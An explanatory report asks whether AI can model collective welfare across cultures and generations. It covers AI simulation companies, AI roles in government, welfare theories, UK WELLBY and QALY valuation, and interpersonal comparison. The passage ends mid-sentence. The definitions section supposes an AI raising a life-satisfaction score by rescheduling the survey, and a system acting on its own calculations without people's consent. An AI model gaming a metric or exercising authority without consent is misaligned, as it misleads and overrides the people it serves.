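# Can AI Model Collective Welfare Across Cultures and Generations, and What Democratic Legitimacy Would That Require?

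## The question and the terms it uses

Collective welfare is how well the lives of a group of people go, taken together. Governments make rough estimates of it whenever they ask whether a tax, a hospital or a sea wall will do more good than harm. Many of the methods come from welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies how well off a whole society is. Some people now want to use artificial intelligence to extend these estimates to more people. In the fullest version of the idea, an AI system would estimate a policy's effects on everyone, including people in cultures far from the policymakers' own and people not yet born, and a government would use the estimates to choose between policies.

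Parts of this already exist. Simile, a Californian company that came out of Stanford research, builds "agentic twins", AI stand-ins for real people that clients can question. It raised $200 million in July 2026, and Daily Research News' *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) quotes its mission as "to simulate all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly." Most of the customers it names are businesses. CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026). But Simile's *The Simulation Company* also lists policy changes among the things clients test. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, the host wonders why politicians should argue over a policy's effects when they could simulate them. Simile's chief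 executive, Joon Sung Park, agrees and adds that the simulation should cover the next five to ten years as well as the present.

A dataset can have as many entries as the world has people and still contain very little about how those people are doing. In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 8.3 billion personas, each a profile of a possible person across as many as 1,290 attributes, such as age, region and attitude to risk. They built it for testing websites, apps and chatbots, and they state that they did not design it to reconstruct identifiable people. One of their sample studies would present the personas with a $2 price rise on a six-pack of soda and count those still willing to pay.

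### Four tasks in one proposal

The proposal sounds like a single enormous computation. It is really four tasks, and they call for quite different kinds of evidence:

1. Measure welfare: find out how well each person's life is going.
2. Compare and combine it: judge whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss, and turn everybody's gains and losses into one ranking of policies.
3. Predict effects on it: work out how each person's welfare would change if the government adopted the policy.
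4. Hold the authority to act on the answer.

Doing one of these well does not accomplish the others. Suppose a statistics office could perfectly measure how well each citizen's life was going, and it scored a retired miner at 4 out of 10 and a student at 8. The office still could not tell whether to fund the miner's clinic or the student's college. It would also need to know what each project would do for them, and to judge how much a gain to someone badly off should count compared with a gain to someone well off. That judgment is partly about fairness, so measurement alone cannot settle it.

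A rule for combining welfare, such as "add up the gains", is easy to write down, but it can't be used to rank policies without measurements and forecasts. Nobody can check the rule against outcomes as they would a forecast, because two people can agree on every fact about a policy and still disagree about whether its benefits to the many make up for its harm to the few.

Prediction is where Simile puts its effort, and here it is easy to take a forecast of behaviour for a forecast of welfare. Simile's *Announcing our $100M Series A* sets aside the question of which outcome is most efficient and asks instead, "What will real people actually do, and why?" For a pharmacy that is a sensible thing to ask. If the twins show that a certain text message gets more patients to take their pills, CVS has learned how to change what patients do. That the pills are good for the patients is something CVS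 has to know from elsewhere, from clinical trials for instance. A casino could run the same kind of simulation to find the message that keeps gamblers at the table, and the forecast might be every bit as accurate. Park told Sequoia Capital that the company scores its simulations by how closely the simulated answers match the spread of real people's answers. It could get a perfect score on that test without having recorded anybody's welfare. (Whether such systems are accurate even about opinions is in dispute: Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they modelled.)

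In Latent Space's *Simulation*, another podcast interview, Park says that most decision-makers care less about what will happen than about how to shape it, a point any version of the proposal has to address. Telling a manager that sales will collapse in two quarters is not much use unless someone can also say what would prevent it, and the same is true of forecasts for a finance minister. To predict what a policy does to welfare, a system has to compare the world with the policy to the world without it, and only one of those worlds will ever exist. Park admits that this kind of evidence is hard to get. His company tries to get it by running randomized controlled trials, experiments that change one thing for some people and not for others. Nobody can run such a trial on the whole world, or on people who will be alive in fifty years.

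Authority is separate from the ability to measure, combine and predict welfare, and that ability does not confer it. A neighbour who correctly works out that a family would be happier in a smaller house has no right to sell their home. Nor does authority ensure a good decision, since a parliament with every right to decide can flood a town by acting on a bad forecast.

Evidence about accuracy bears on whether people should grant a system authority, since they would be foolish to hand power to one that measures or predicts badly. But they still have to grant it, and a system that exercises power without their agreement, on the basis of its calculations alone, is in the same position as the neighbour.

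### What the words mean

People often say "what people want" and mean any of three things. A retired nurse with a bad knee can keep them apart.

*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. When an operation ends the nurse's pain and she can visit her friends again, her welfare rises.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. The nurse prefers driving to walking and keeps driving after the operation, though walking would do her good, so in this case her preference does not match her welfare.

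A *value* is a standard a person uses to judge what is good or right, including for others. The nurse thinks her city owes its children decent schools, so she votes for a school tax that will cost her money and bring her no benefit.

An AI system that took her vote as evidence that the tax makes her better off would be wrong about her welfare. A system that threw out her vote because the tax makes her worse off would be right about her welfare, but it would wrongly ignore her opinion about how the city should be run, which is what the vote was for.

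A *language model* is an AI system, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Li and colleagues used three of them (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) to play their personas. The model receives a profile and then answers questions or clicks through a website as a person with that profile might. In 366 of 400 controlled trials, the model kept to its assigned trait, showing it where the profile called for it and holding it back where the profile did not. This is good evidence that the models can act a part, but a model could stay in character as an anxious sixty-year-old farmer in every trial and still be wrong about how actual farmers' lives are going.

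*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits that people gave it. Suppose a government asks a system for the cheapest way to raise life satisfaction, and the system proposes moving the national survey to the first sunny week of the school holidays. This would raise the score without improving anyone's life. An aligned system would have looked for the cheapest way to improve people's lives, which is what the government meant.

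*Democratic legitimacy* is the standing a decision-maker has to decide for others because those subject to its decisions authorised it and can contest those decisions as equals. An elected council has this standing when it closes a street to cars, because residents chose the councillors, can take them to court and can vote them out. A consultancy that closed the street on its own would lack it, even with a better traffic model. Philosophers disagree about how much good results can add to that standing.

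An AI system can easily be aligned without being legitimate. It could follow its owner's instructions exactly, and so be perfectly aligned with the owner, while the millions of people it affects never agreed to those instructions or had any way to object to them.

### Advising, recommending by default and deciding

How much legitimacy a system needs depends on what happens to its answer.

An AI *advises* when it offers information or an opinion and nothing follows until a person acts. The United Arab Emirates has given an AI this role at the top of its government. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, from June 2025, says that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, analysing its decisions in real time and giving technical advice. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence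 System* now describes the system, in the present tense, as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards.

An AI *recommends by default* when its answer takes effect unless somebody intervenes. For example, a finance ministry might fund whichever project the system ranks highest unless the minister objects within ten days. The minister has the same formal power to refuse as with an adviser, but now has to act to reject a recommendation rather than to follow it. A minister with forty rankings to review will probably let most of them stand.

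An AI *decides* when its answer takes effect and no person has a say first. Albania announced something like this in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to Diella, a virtual assistant from the state's online services portal. He said that it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. His other statements are hard to reconcile with that. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him saying that the government is not delegating final decisions to Diella. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the Media and Information Agency, the government's press service, he promises that technology will support every stage of public procurement but people will still make the decisions.

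About a year after Diella's appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in El País (Uruguay). So for now, Diella is better evidence of what a government is willing to announce than of what happens when software awards contracts.

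But the announcement did quickly expose the problem of authority. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the new minister made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the matter to the Constitutional Court. Rama had defended Diella by saying that technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffees. Prosecutors have since accused officials at the state agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to do this, but the people who run such a system can still favor their friends.

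Governments can also slide from one arrangement to another. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the Emirati cabinet approved a list of federal services in May 2026 to move to "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The change may do no more than speed up permits. But a ministry that starts by asking a system for its opinion, and gets used to good answers, could end up with the ten-day rule without anyone having argued for it.

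### A transfer or a flood barrier

The rest of this report uses an invented case. Two populations, North and South, have 10 million people each. In surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, the average answer is 7 in North and 5 in South. In 50 years, another 20 million people will be alive, with an average rating of 7. A public body can pay for one of two projects.

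The first project is a cash transfer. It raises life satisfaction for one year, by 0.1 points in North and 0.4 in South, and does nothing for the future people. The other is a flood barrier, which adds 0.2 points in North, nothing in South and 0.3 for the future people, again counting one year for each group. To get a total, multiply each gain by the number of people who receive it:

| Group | People | Satisfaction now or expected | Gain from transfer | Total from transfer | Gain from barrier | Total from barrier |
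|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 million | 7 | 0.1 | 1 million | 0.2 | 2 million |
| South | 10 million | 5 | 0.4 | 4 million | 0 | 0 |
| Future people | 20 million | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 6 million |
| All | 40 million | | | 5 million | | 8 million |

The totals are in WELLBYs, the economists' term for one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. If the points are simply added up, the barrier has the higher total, 8 million to 5 million.

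That sum assumes all four tasks are done. It treats a survey answer as a measure of how someone's life is going, and a tenth of a point as the same amount of welfare in North as in South, and in 50 years as today. It assumes somebody knows what a barrier will do for people whose parents are mostly not born yet. It leaves out who chose to add the numbers this way, and whether anyone in South, where the barrier does nothing, had a chance to object. Later sections examine these assumptions one at a time and test whether the barrier still comes out ahead.

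## What welfare is and how governments measure it

The flood barrier's 8 million WELLBYs come from people's ratings of their own lives. Whether those ratings measure welfare depends on what welfare is, which philosophers have never agreed on. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted their answers into three groups. On the first view, a life goes better the more pleasant it is. On the second, it goes better the more the person gets what she wants. On the third, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

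Usually it doesn't matter which view is right. The retired nurse's knee operation was good for her on every view, because it ended her pain, she wanted it, and health is on everybody's list of what is good for people. The views conflict in more unusual cases, and the measures that governments use conflict in many of the same ones.

### Three theories and a hard case for each

Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go better or worse. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, attacked it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone using it would float in a tank but feel as though she were writing a great novel or making a friend, and she wouldn't know it was an illusion. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to write the novel and not just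 feel as if they had. If they are right to refuse, two lives can feel the same while one goes better than the other.

Hedonists reply that people might refuse the machine for other reasons, such as distrust of it, children to look after, or a dislike of giving up the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested the last of these in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that their present life was the simulation, then asked whether they would leave it. When he told them nothing about the life outside, roughly half chose to stay. That weakens Nozick's argument, since attachment to the familiar seems to explain part of people's reluctance. But it doesn't show that hedonism is right, because the other half wanted to leave a life that had felt fine.

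Preference theories can easily explain why the machine is bad for people who don't want it. The problem with these theories is that people learn to want what they can get. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, gives an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows in that society were badly deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who lacked reliable clean water but showed no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them about it. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances *adaptive preferences*.

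The usual solution is to count the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had thought clearly. Nussbaum's case gives this some support, because the women began to demand clean water and electricity after the programme. But nobody can observe such preferences directly. An official who overrules what a woman says she wants, on the grounds that she would want something else under those conditions, may only be replacing her preferences with his own.

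An objective list avoids this problem, since malnutrition is bad for the widow whatever she says about it. But suppose the list includes friendship, and a woman who has had plenty of it gives up all company to live alone in the mountains. After ten years, she has no regrets. It seems strange to insist that her life would go better with a weekly visitor she would hate.

A defender can say that the hermit really is missing something good, as a tone-deaf person misses something in music, but that this gives nobody a right to send the visitor. Others accept a hybrid view, in which friendship benefits only people who also welcome it. This gives the right answer about the hermit, but it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, because a girl whose parents taught her that school isn't for girls may not welcome an education.

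### Counting what people are able to do

Sen and Nussbaum answer the slightly different question of what a government should count. Sen uses the word *functionings* for the things a person does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in local politics. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A monk who fasts and a farmer who starves may be equally underfed, but the monk could eat, so on the capability approach the government owes the farmer something it does not owe the monk.

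This deals well with the hermit, because a government meets its obligation to her by leaving the road to the village open, even if she stays on her mountain. It also deals well with the contented widow, who lacks the opportunity to be healthy whether or not she complains.

Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Sen has declined to fix a list and wants each society to choose one through public discussion. Capabilities are hard to measure under either approach, because a surveyor can see what people did more easily than what they could have done. Opportunities also may not be enough for welfare. Someone with every opportunity can still be miserable, and a measure of capabilities alone would miss that.

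### What people will pay

Cost-benefit analysis measures welfare by people's preferences. Officials value a benefit at the most that people would give up to have it, add up these sums, and compare them with the costs. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) sets out the British version, which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. Officials start from market prices. For things without a market, they look at how people behave. For example, if houses near a park sell for more than similar houses elsewhere, officials can use the difference to value the park. They use surveys about willingness to pay only when they lack good evidence of that kind, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

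Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. A poor family may need a quiet street as much as a rich family does and still offer a tenth as much for it. People can also want what is bad for them, and HM Treasury accepts that a product may harm buyers in ways its price does not reflect.

Defenders answer that people know their own lives better than an official does, and that they, rather than the official, bear the consequences of their mistakes. The method also works for small benefits, such as a few extra trips to the cinema, where the ticket price is a reasonable first estimate of their value. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) expresses little confidence in using life satisfaction to value such trips.

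The Treasury rewrote the Green Book in February 2026. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the analytical foundations did not change, but the new edition places more emphasis on judgement. Officials may no longer reject a project just because its benefit-cost ratio is below a threshold, and must also weigh risks, effects on different groups, and benefits they cannot price.

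### Years of healthy life

Health services often use the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health. Researchers describe a patient's health along a few dimensions, typically mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and use public surveys to give each state of health a weight. If people think ten years in some state are as good as eight years in full health, a year in that state counts as 0.8 QALYs. A state as bad as death counts as 0, and some states score below that.

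The QALY therefore mixes two theories, because researchers write the list and the public's preferences set the weights. It leaves out everything that isn't health, such as loneliness or a sense of purpose. A deeper objection, from disability campaigners, is that if walking is on the list, an extra year of life for someone who can't walk earns fewer QALYs than an extra year for someone who can. Defenders reply that a health service with a fixed budget has to choose between treatments anyway, and that a published formula is easier to challenge than a doctor's private judgement.

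### Building a WELLBY

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people four questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. One is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The others ask how worthwhile the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, similarly separates judgements of life, feelings and sense of purpose in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), an update to its guidelines that shortened the core set of questions to three. Close to 90% of OECD members now collect data on life satisfaction, according to the OECD's *Executive summary*.

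A hedonist would probably use the questions about happiness and anxiety. HM Treasury's guidance begins by defining wellbeing as how people feel, but it recommends a standard monetary value only for life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is a judgement as well as a feeling, and people can base that judgement on whatever they think matters.

Officials estimate a policy's effect by comparing the life satisfaction of people it affected with that of similar people it did not, ideally in a randomized trial, rather than by asking people how much it improved their lives. For unemployment, the UK estimate in the guidance is a loss of 0.46 points, on top of the effect of lost wages. If 1,000 people each spend a year out of work, the total loss is 460 WELLBYs, or 230 if they find jobs after six months.

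The next step is to turn WELLBYs into pounds. HM Treasury recommends £13,000 for each one, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, all in 2019 prices. A year's unemployment for those 1,000 people then costs just under £6 million in welfare, before counting their wages. The two ends of the range come from different arguments:

- *The low figure* starts from the price of a QALY, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8. The Treasury assumes that a life as bad as death would score 1. A QALY therefore covers seven points, and £70,158 divided by 7 is £10,023.
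- *The high figure* starts from income. In the study the Treasury relies on, life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income. At average earnings of £30,673, an extra point is then worth £30,673 divided by 1.96, or £15,649.

The Treasury rounds these figures and takes the midpoint. The low figure is quite sensitive to the guess about which life rating is equivalent to death. A small British survey put that rating at around 2, which would raise the low figure to about £11,700. The Treasury chose a lower rating partly because far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than take their own lives.

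The price of a QALY comes from surveys of what people would pay to reduce risks to their lives. This is a little odd, because the WELLBY's supporters often present it as an alternative to willingness to pay, yet its price depends on willingness to pay at both ends. Officials don't need a price for the WELLBY when choosing between two ways of raising satisfaction. In one of the Treasury's made-up examples, a £2,000 patient support programme costs about £3,200 per WELLBY and a £550 group programme costs £1,000 per WELLBY, so the group programme is better value whatever a WELLBY is worth.

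The methods can give quite different values. For a sewer flood inside a home, the guidance reports a loss of £145,220 per property using WELLBYs, and £101,500 from asking people what they would pay. HM Treasury suggests this is partly because the first figure comes from people whose homes had flooded, and the second from people imagining a lower risk of flooding.

Life satisfaction is open to two of the objections above. Someone in Nozick's machine would presumably give her life a 10, and the Bengali widows might have rated theirs highly too. Defenders point out that people don't get used to everything. In the studies the Treasury cites, satisfaction stays low for as long as unemployment lasts, and mental illness seems to have a permanent effect. This is good evidence that the scores pick up lasting harm. It is weaker evidence about people who have been deprived all their lives and have no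 better time to compare with. (Whether two people who both answer 7 are equally well off is a further problem, and the next section takes it up.)

The £13,000 figure is still current. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, planned to update the guidance, she cited the 2021 edition and promised no new one. Analysts therefore have to adjust the 2019 price for inflation and growth themselves. The government has also hired London Economics, a consultancy, to put prices on a set of social and community benefits, under a £75,300 contract listed on Contracts Finder (2026). But the World Wellbeing Movement, a campaign group, complains in *Wellbeing and the Budget* that departments use the guidance in a "limited and inconsistent way".

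### The same £1,000

Suppose a government gives £1,000 each to two people, one with an income of £10,000 a year and the other with an income of £100,000. Measured by willingness to pay, the two gifts are worth the same, because the most either person would pay for £1,000 is £1,000.

Measuring life satisfaction gives a very different result. If life satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, the gain depends on the percentage rise in income, which is 10% for the poorer person and 1% for the richer. With the Treasury's coefficient of 1.96, the poorer person gains 0.187 points of life satisfaction for a year and the richer person gains 0.020.

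The Green Book also has its own income adjustment, called distributional weighting. Officials divide the national median income by a group's median income, raise the result to the power of 1.3, and multiply the group's benefit by that number. The last row of the table assumes a national median of £30,000 and treats each person's income as the median for their group.

| Method | Value to the poorer person | Value to the richer person | Ratio |
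|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | £1,000 | £1,000 | 1 |
| Life satisfaction, at £13,000 a point | £2,430 | £250 | about 10 |
| Green Book weights | £4,170 | £210 | about 20 |

The first two rows differ because of the price put on a point of satisfaction. On the Treasury's income formula, the poorer person would pay about £5,100 for one more point and the richer person about £51,000, because the richer person has ten times the money. Valuing each person's gain at their own price makes both gifts worth roughly £1,000. Using a single price of £13,000 for both people removes the advantage the richer person gets from a higher price.

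It is uncertain how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists values from 1.0 to 1.5 for the exponent, which would make a small gift worth between 10 and 32 times as much to the poorer person. Some economists would leave out the weights and have governments pick the projects with the largest total benefits, then help the poor through taxes and cash payments. This works if governments actually make the payments. HM Treasury tells officials who use weights to show ministers the figures with and without them.

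A flat price doesn't change the ranking of the barrier and the transfer. At £13,000 a point, before discounting, the barrier is worth £104 billion and the transfer £65 billion. Using willingness to pay instead could change the gap a good deal. If North is richer than South, its residents would offer more for each tenth of a point, which would favour the barrier.

### Indices and dashboards

The best-known index is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It draws heavily on Sen's work on capabilities. It combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. Statisticians score each part from 0 to 1. A life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 years scores 1, so a country where people live to 72 on average scores 0.8. Then they multiply the three scores and take the cube root.

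Multiplying the three scores penalises countries whose scores are uneven. A country that scores 0.8 on all three parts gets 0.8 overall, while one with 1, 1 and 0.4 gets 0.74, though the simple average is the same. The index leaves out political freedom, inequality within a country and what people think of their own lives. Giving schooling the same weight as long life was also a judgement. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who launched the index, knew that it was crude, but he argued that only another single number could compete with national income for politicians' attention.

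Statistics offices can also publish the parts separately, as a dashboard. Britain's dashboard covers ten areas, including health, relationships and the environment, and mixes facts such as crime rates with people's own reports. In September 2025 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe released guidelines for building national sets of well-being indicators, according to IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP*.

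A dashboard doesn't hide a disputed choice of weights inside a formula, but somebody still has to make that choice. A dashboard for the flood barrier might show fewer drownings and fewer lost school days in North but no improvement in South, and a minister would have to decide whether that was better than the cash transfer.

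## Comparing welfare between people and between cultures

The barrier's lead over the transfer, 8 million points to 5 million, depends on a tenth of a point meaning as much in South as in North. The British economist Lionel Robbins thought no science could establish this. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that an economist can learn which of two things a woman prefers by watching what she chooses, but that no observation shows whether her satisfaction is larger than her neighbour's.

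Robbins was attacking a popular argument for taxing the rich to help the poor, which held that an extra pound does more good to someone who has few of them. He explained how he came to doubt it in his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He had read about an Indian official who tried to explain utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, to a Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that this could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to prove him wrong as one could on a question of fact.

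Robbins did not go so far as to call comparisons of welfare between people meaningless, though he is often credited with that view. A Mises Wire article points this out, although it argues for banning such comparisons from economics. Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness when he argued about politics. He thought this was an ethical assumption that economists should admit to making, and he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

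They turned out to be larger than that. By 1939 some economists had begun a "New Welfare Economics" that, as *Values in Economic Science* recounts, did without interpersonal comparisons. One of its tests was whether a policy's winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But if the winners never pay, an official who approves the policy is treating a pound as worth the same to everyone. That is itself an interpersonal comparison, and the case of the two £1,000 gifts showed that it is not very plausible.

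### Imagining another person's life

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, defended comparing welfare between people in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which also contains his theorem about adding up welfare. He thought Robbins had treated two different doubts as one.

One difficulty is that two people might be alike in everything anyone can observe and still differ in how much they feel. Suppose two patients have the same burn, the same medical history and the same reactions to treatment. Insisting that one of them feels ten times the pain would mean inventing a difference for no reason, which scientists do not accept elsewhere. This is a fairly good answer to the Brahmin who claims an extraordinary capacity for happiness, unless he can point to something about himself that would explain it.

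The other doubt arises because people differ in their tastes and upbringing. Harsanyi thought observers could deal with this by imagining themselves in another person's place with that person's tastes. A vegetarian who wants to know how good a steak dinner is for a butcher should imagine liking steak. Psychology can help observers do this, and mistakes in doing so are ordinary mistakes of fact.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow discussed comparisons of this kind in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, calling them *extended sympathy*. An observer judges, for example, that it is better to be the retired nurse after her operation than the miner without a clinic. Such judgments rank the lives but don't show how much better one is than another. Harsanyi's observer can measure these differences by imagining gambles. If she would be equally happy to be the student for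 certain or to toss a coin between being the nurse and being the miner, she rates the student's life exactly halfway between the other two.

Two observers may imagine the same lives perfectly and still disagree about which is better. For example, an observer who cares about privacy would rather be an engineer who lives alone in a city flat, while one who cares about family would rather be a grandmother who shares a house with eight relatives. Harsanyi expected observers with enough knowledge to agree, because whatever made them differ, such as their own childhoods, could become part of the description of the lives they were ranking.

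John Broome, a British philosopher, replied in *A Cause of Preference Is Not an Object of Preference* (1993) that a childhood may explain why an observer values privacy, but it isn't one of the things she is choosing between. She can accept that she would have loved a crowded house if she had grown up in one, and still value privacy. Broome seems to be right, so imagined comparisons are most convincing when two lives differ in something nearly everyone cares about, such as pain or hunger, and least convincing when the lives follow different ideals.

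Another approach is to look for a natural unit of happiness. The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest improvement in happiness that a person can notice as the same amount for everybody. Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist who argues against Robbins in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, takes up this proposal. But some people may be better at noticing small differences. A wine taster who can tell apart twice as many grades of pleasure as her friend doesn't necessarily enjoy her best evening twice as much.

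### Levels and differences

Economists distinguish comparability of *levels*, which means being able to tell who is better off, from comparability of *differences*, which means being able to tell whose welfare changed more. One can be possible without the other. A photograph of two climbers on a mountain may show who is higher without showing how far either has climbed. If we knew only how many metres each had climbed, we could tell who had gained more height but not who was higher, since they may have started from different camps.

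| Comparison | Example | What a government can conclude | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | South is worse off than North | Who is worst off | Whether South's gain from the transfer is bigger than North's gain from the barrier |
| Differences | A gain in South is twice as big as a gain in North | Which project has the larger total gain | Who was worse off to begin with |
| Levels and differences | Both of the above | Which project is better if gains to the worse off get a given extra weight | How much extra weight to give them |

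These distinctions can be stated exactly by giving each person a number for welfare. If only levels are comparable, an analyst may replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order, as long as she changes everyone's in the same way. If only differences are comparable, she may add a different constant to each person's numbers but must multiply them all by the same factor. If both are comparable, everyone must get the same constant and the same factor. A conclusion is sound only if it holds after every change the rules allow. Adding a constant to South's numbers doesn't affect the barrier's lead, because a gain is one number minus another and the constant cancels out. But multiplying South's numbers alone may eliminate that lead.

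### Why one person's 7 may be another's 5

People can use the life satisfaction scale differently, with some agreeing with almost anything, some preferring the ends of the scale and others staying near the middle. Barrington-Leigh (2024) shows that many respondents use only a few favourite numbers, and that education predicts who does so. This habit has probably led researchers to underestimate how much income and education improve people's lives. School may also affect how people use the scale. Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez (2018) found a link between a country's pass mark for school tests and the average well-being its people report. Someone who needed 6 out of 10 to pass may consider a 6 barely acceptable.

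Translation adds to the problem, because "satisfied" may express stronger approval in one language than its nearest equivalent does in another. Careful studies have several people translate, review and pretest each question. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, for instance, reports testing a translated questionnaire on 1,217 adults. Such a test can show whether the Korean questions measure related things, but not that a score of 7 in Korea represents the same level of welfare as a 7 in the United States.

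One way to correct for differences in how people use rating scales is the *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an invented person whose life every respondent rates. Suppose it describes Maria, who has a steady job, a bad back and two close friends. If Ana gives Maria's life a 7 and Ben gives it a 5, then Ben probably uses lower numbers for the same quality of life, and researchers can raise his rating of his own life to make it comparable with Ana's. The economist Angus Deaton and others have objected that Ana and Ben may be picturing different lives for Maria, because people fill in the missing details from their own circumstances. Some people also feel more sympathy for her than others do.

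In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used *calibration questions* to try to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. These questions should have the same true answer for everybody. One set asks how dark three circles are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the average person rates the circles 40, 60 and 80, and Rosa rates them 50, 60 and 70. Her answers are half the average person's plus 30. If she rates her satisfaction with life at 70, that corresponds to 80 on the average person's scale, and a later rise of 5 points in her rating corresponds to a rise of 10.

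Two numbers are enough to describe how Rosa answers. A *shifter* moves all her answers up or down, and a *stretcher* widens or narrows the range she uses. If people have different shifters, comparisons of their levels are unreliable, but their gains can still be compared. Different stretchers make comparisons of gains unreliable, which is the problem for the barrier.

Among 3,358 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, people who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to give high numbers for their well-being. About three-fifths of the variation in how people used scales appeared whatever the question was about. The rest was specific to certain topics, and calibration questions about circles can't correct for it. Stretchers were also quite stable, with nearly 90% of the variation in them persisting when people answered again about seven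 weeks later.

When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for random error and for differences in how people use the rating scale, the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half, so much of the apparent inequality in well-being may not be real. But the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income barely changed. Different groups used the scale in much the same way around 70, which was about the average life satisfaction rating, and differed more around 55.

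With so few calibration questions, the corrections are too noisy to use on individuals, and the researchers applied them only to groups. The participants also poorly represented the world's population. Caspar Kaiser, one of the paper's reviewers for The Unjournal, called the method a major innovation but asked for more diverse and reliable samples.

### Uneven steps

Even if everybody used the scale in the same way, the step from 4 to 5 might be a bigger improvement in someone's life than the step from 8 to 9. Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that this makes it almost impossible to say which of two groups is happier on average.

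Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The second town's average is 6.5, so it seems happier. Now suppose the steps near the top of the scale are small, so that people who answer 9 have a welfare of 7, while the lower answers are accurate. The order of the answers is the same, but the second town's average welfare is now 5.5, below the first town's 6.

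This can't happen if one group has a larger share of its people above every point on the scale. But Bond and Lang think that in large samples two groups' distributions will almost always cross somewhere. People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. For example, Purdue University (2019) quotes Bond's worry that an American survey whose top category is "very happy" doesn't measure differences in intensity within a category.

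Economists often use ordered probit, which assumes that the happiness behind people's answers follows a bell curve. This doesn't avoid the difficulty. Fabian et al. (2024) show that when the answers also follow a bell curve, the method implies even steps between them. If happiness instead follows a log-normal curve, with most people bunched together and a few far above them, the ranking can change. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* re-tests nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, disability and differences between countries, and cannot establish any of them without an assumption of this kind.

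Some economists have suggested comparing median happiness, because the median person stays in the middle however uneven the steps on the happiness scale are. This works for deciding which group's typical member is happier, but not for adding up gains.

The most thorough reply so far accepts the mathematics and asks how uneven the steps really are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, had 1,127 people in Britain and America place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, according to how far apart they had felt when answering a question about life satisfaction. The researchers then measured how unequal the gaps were:

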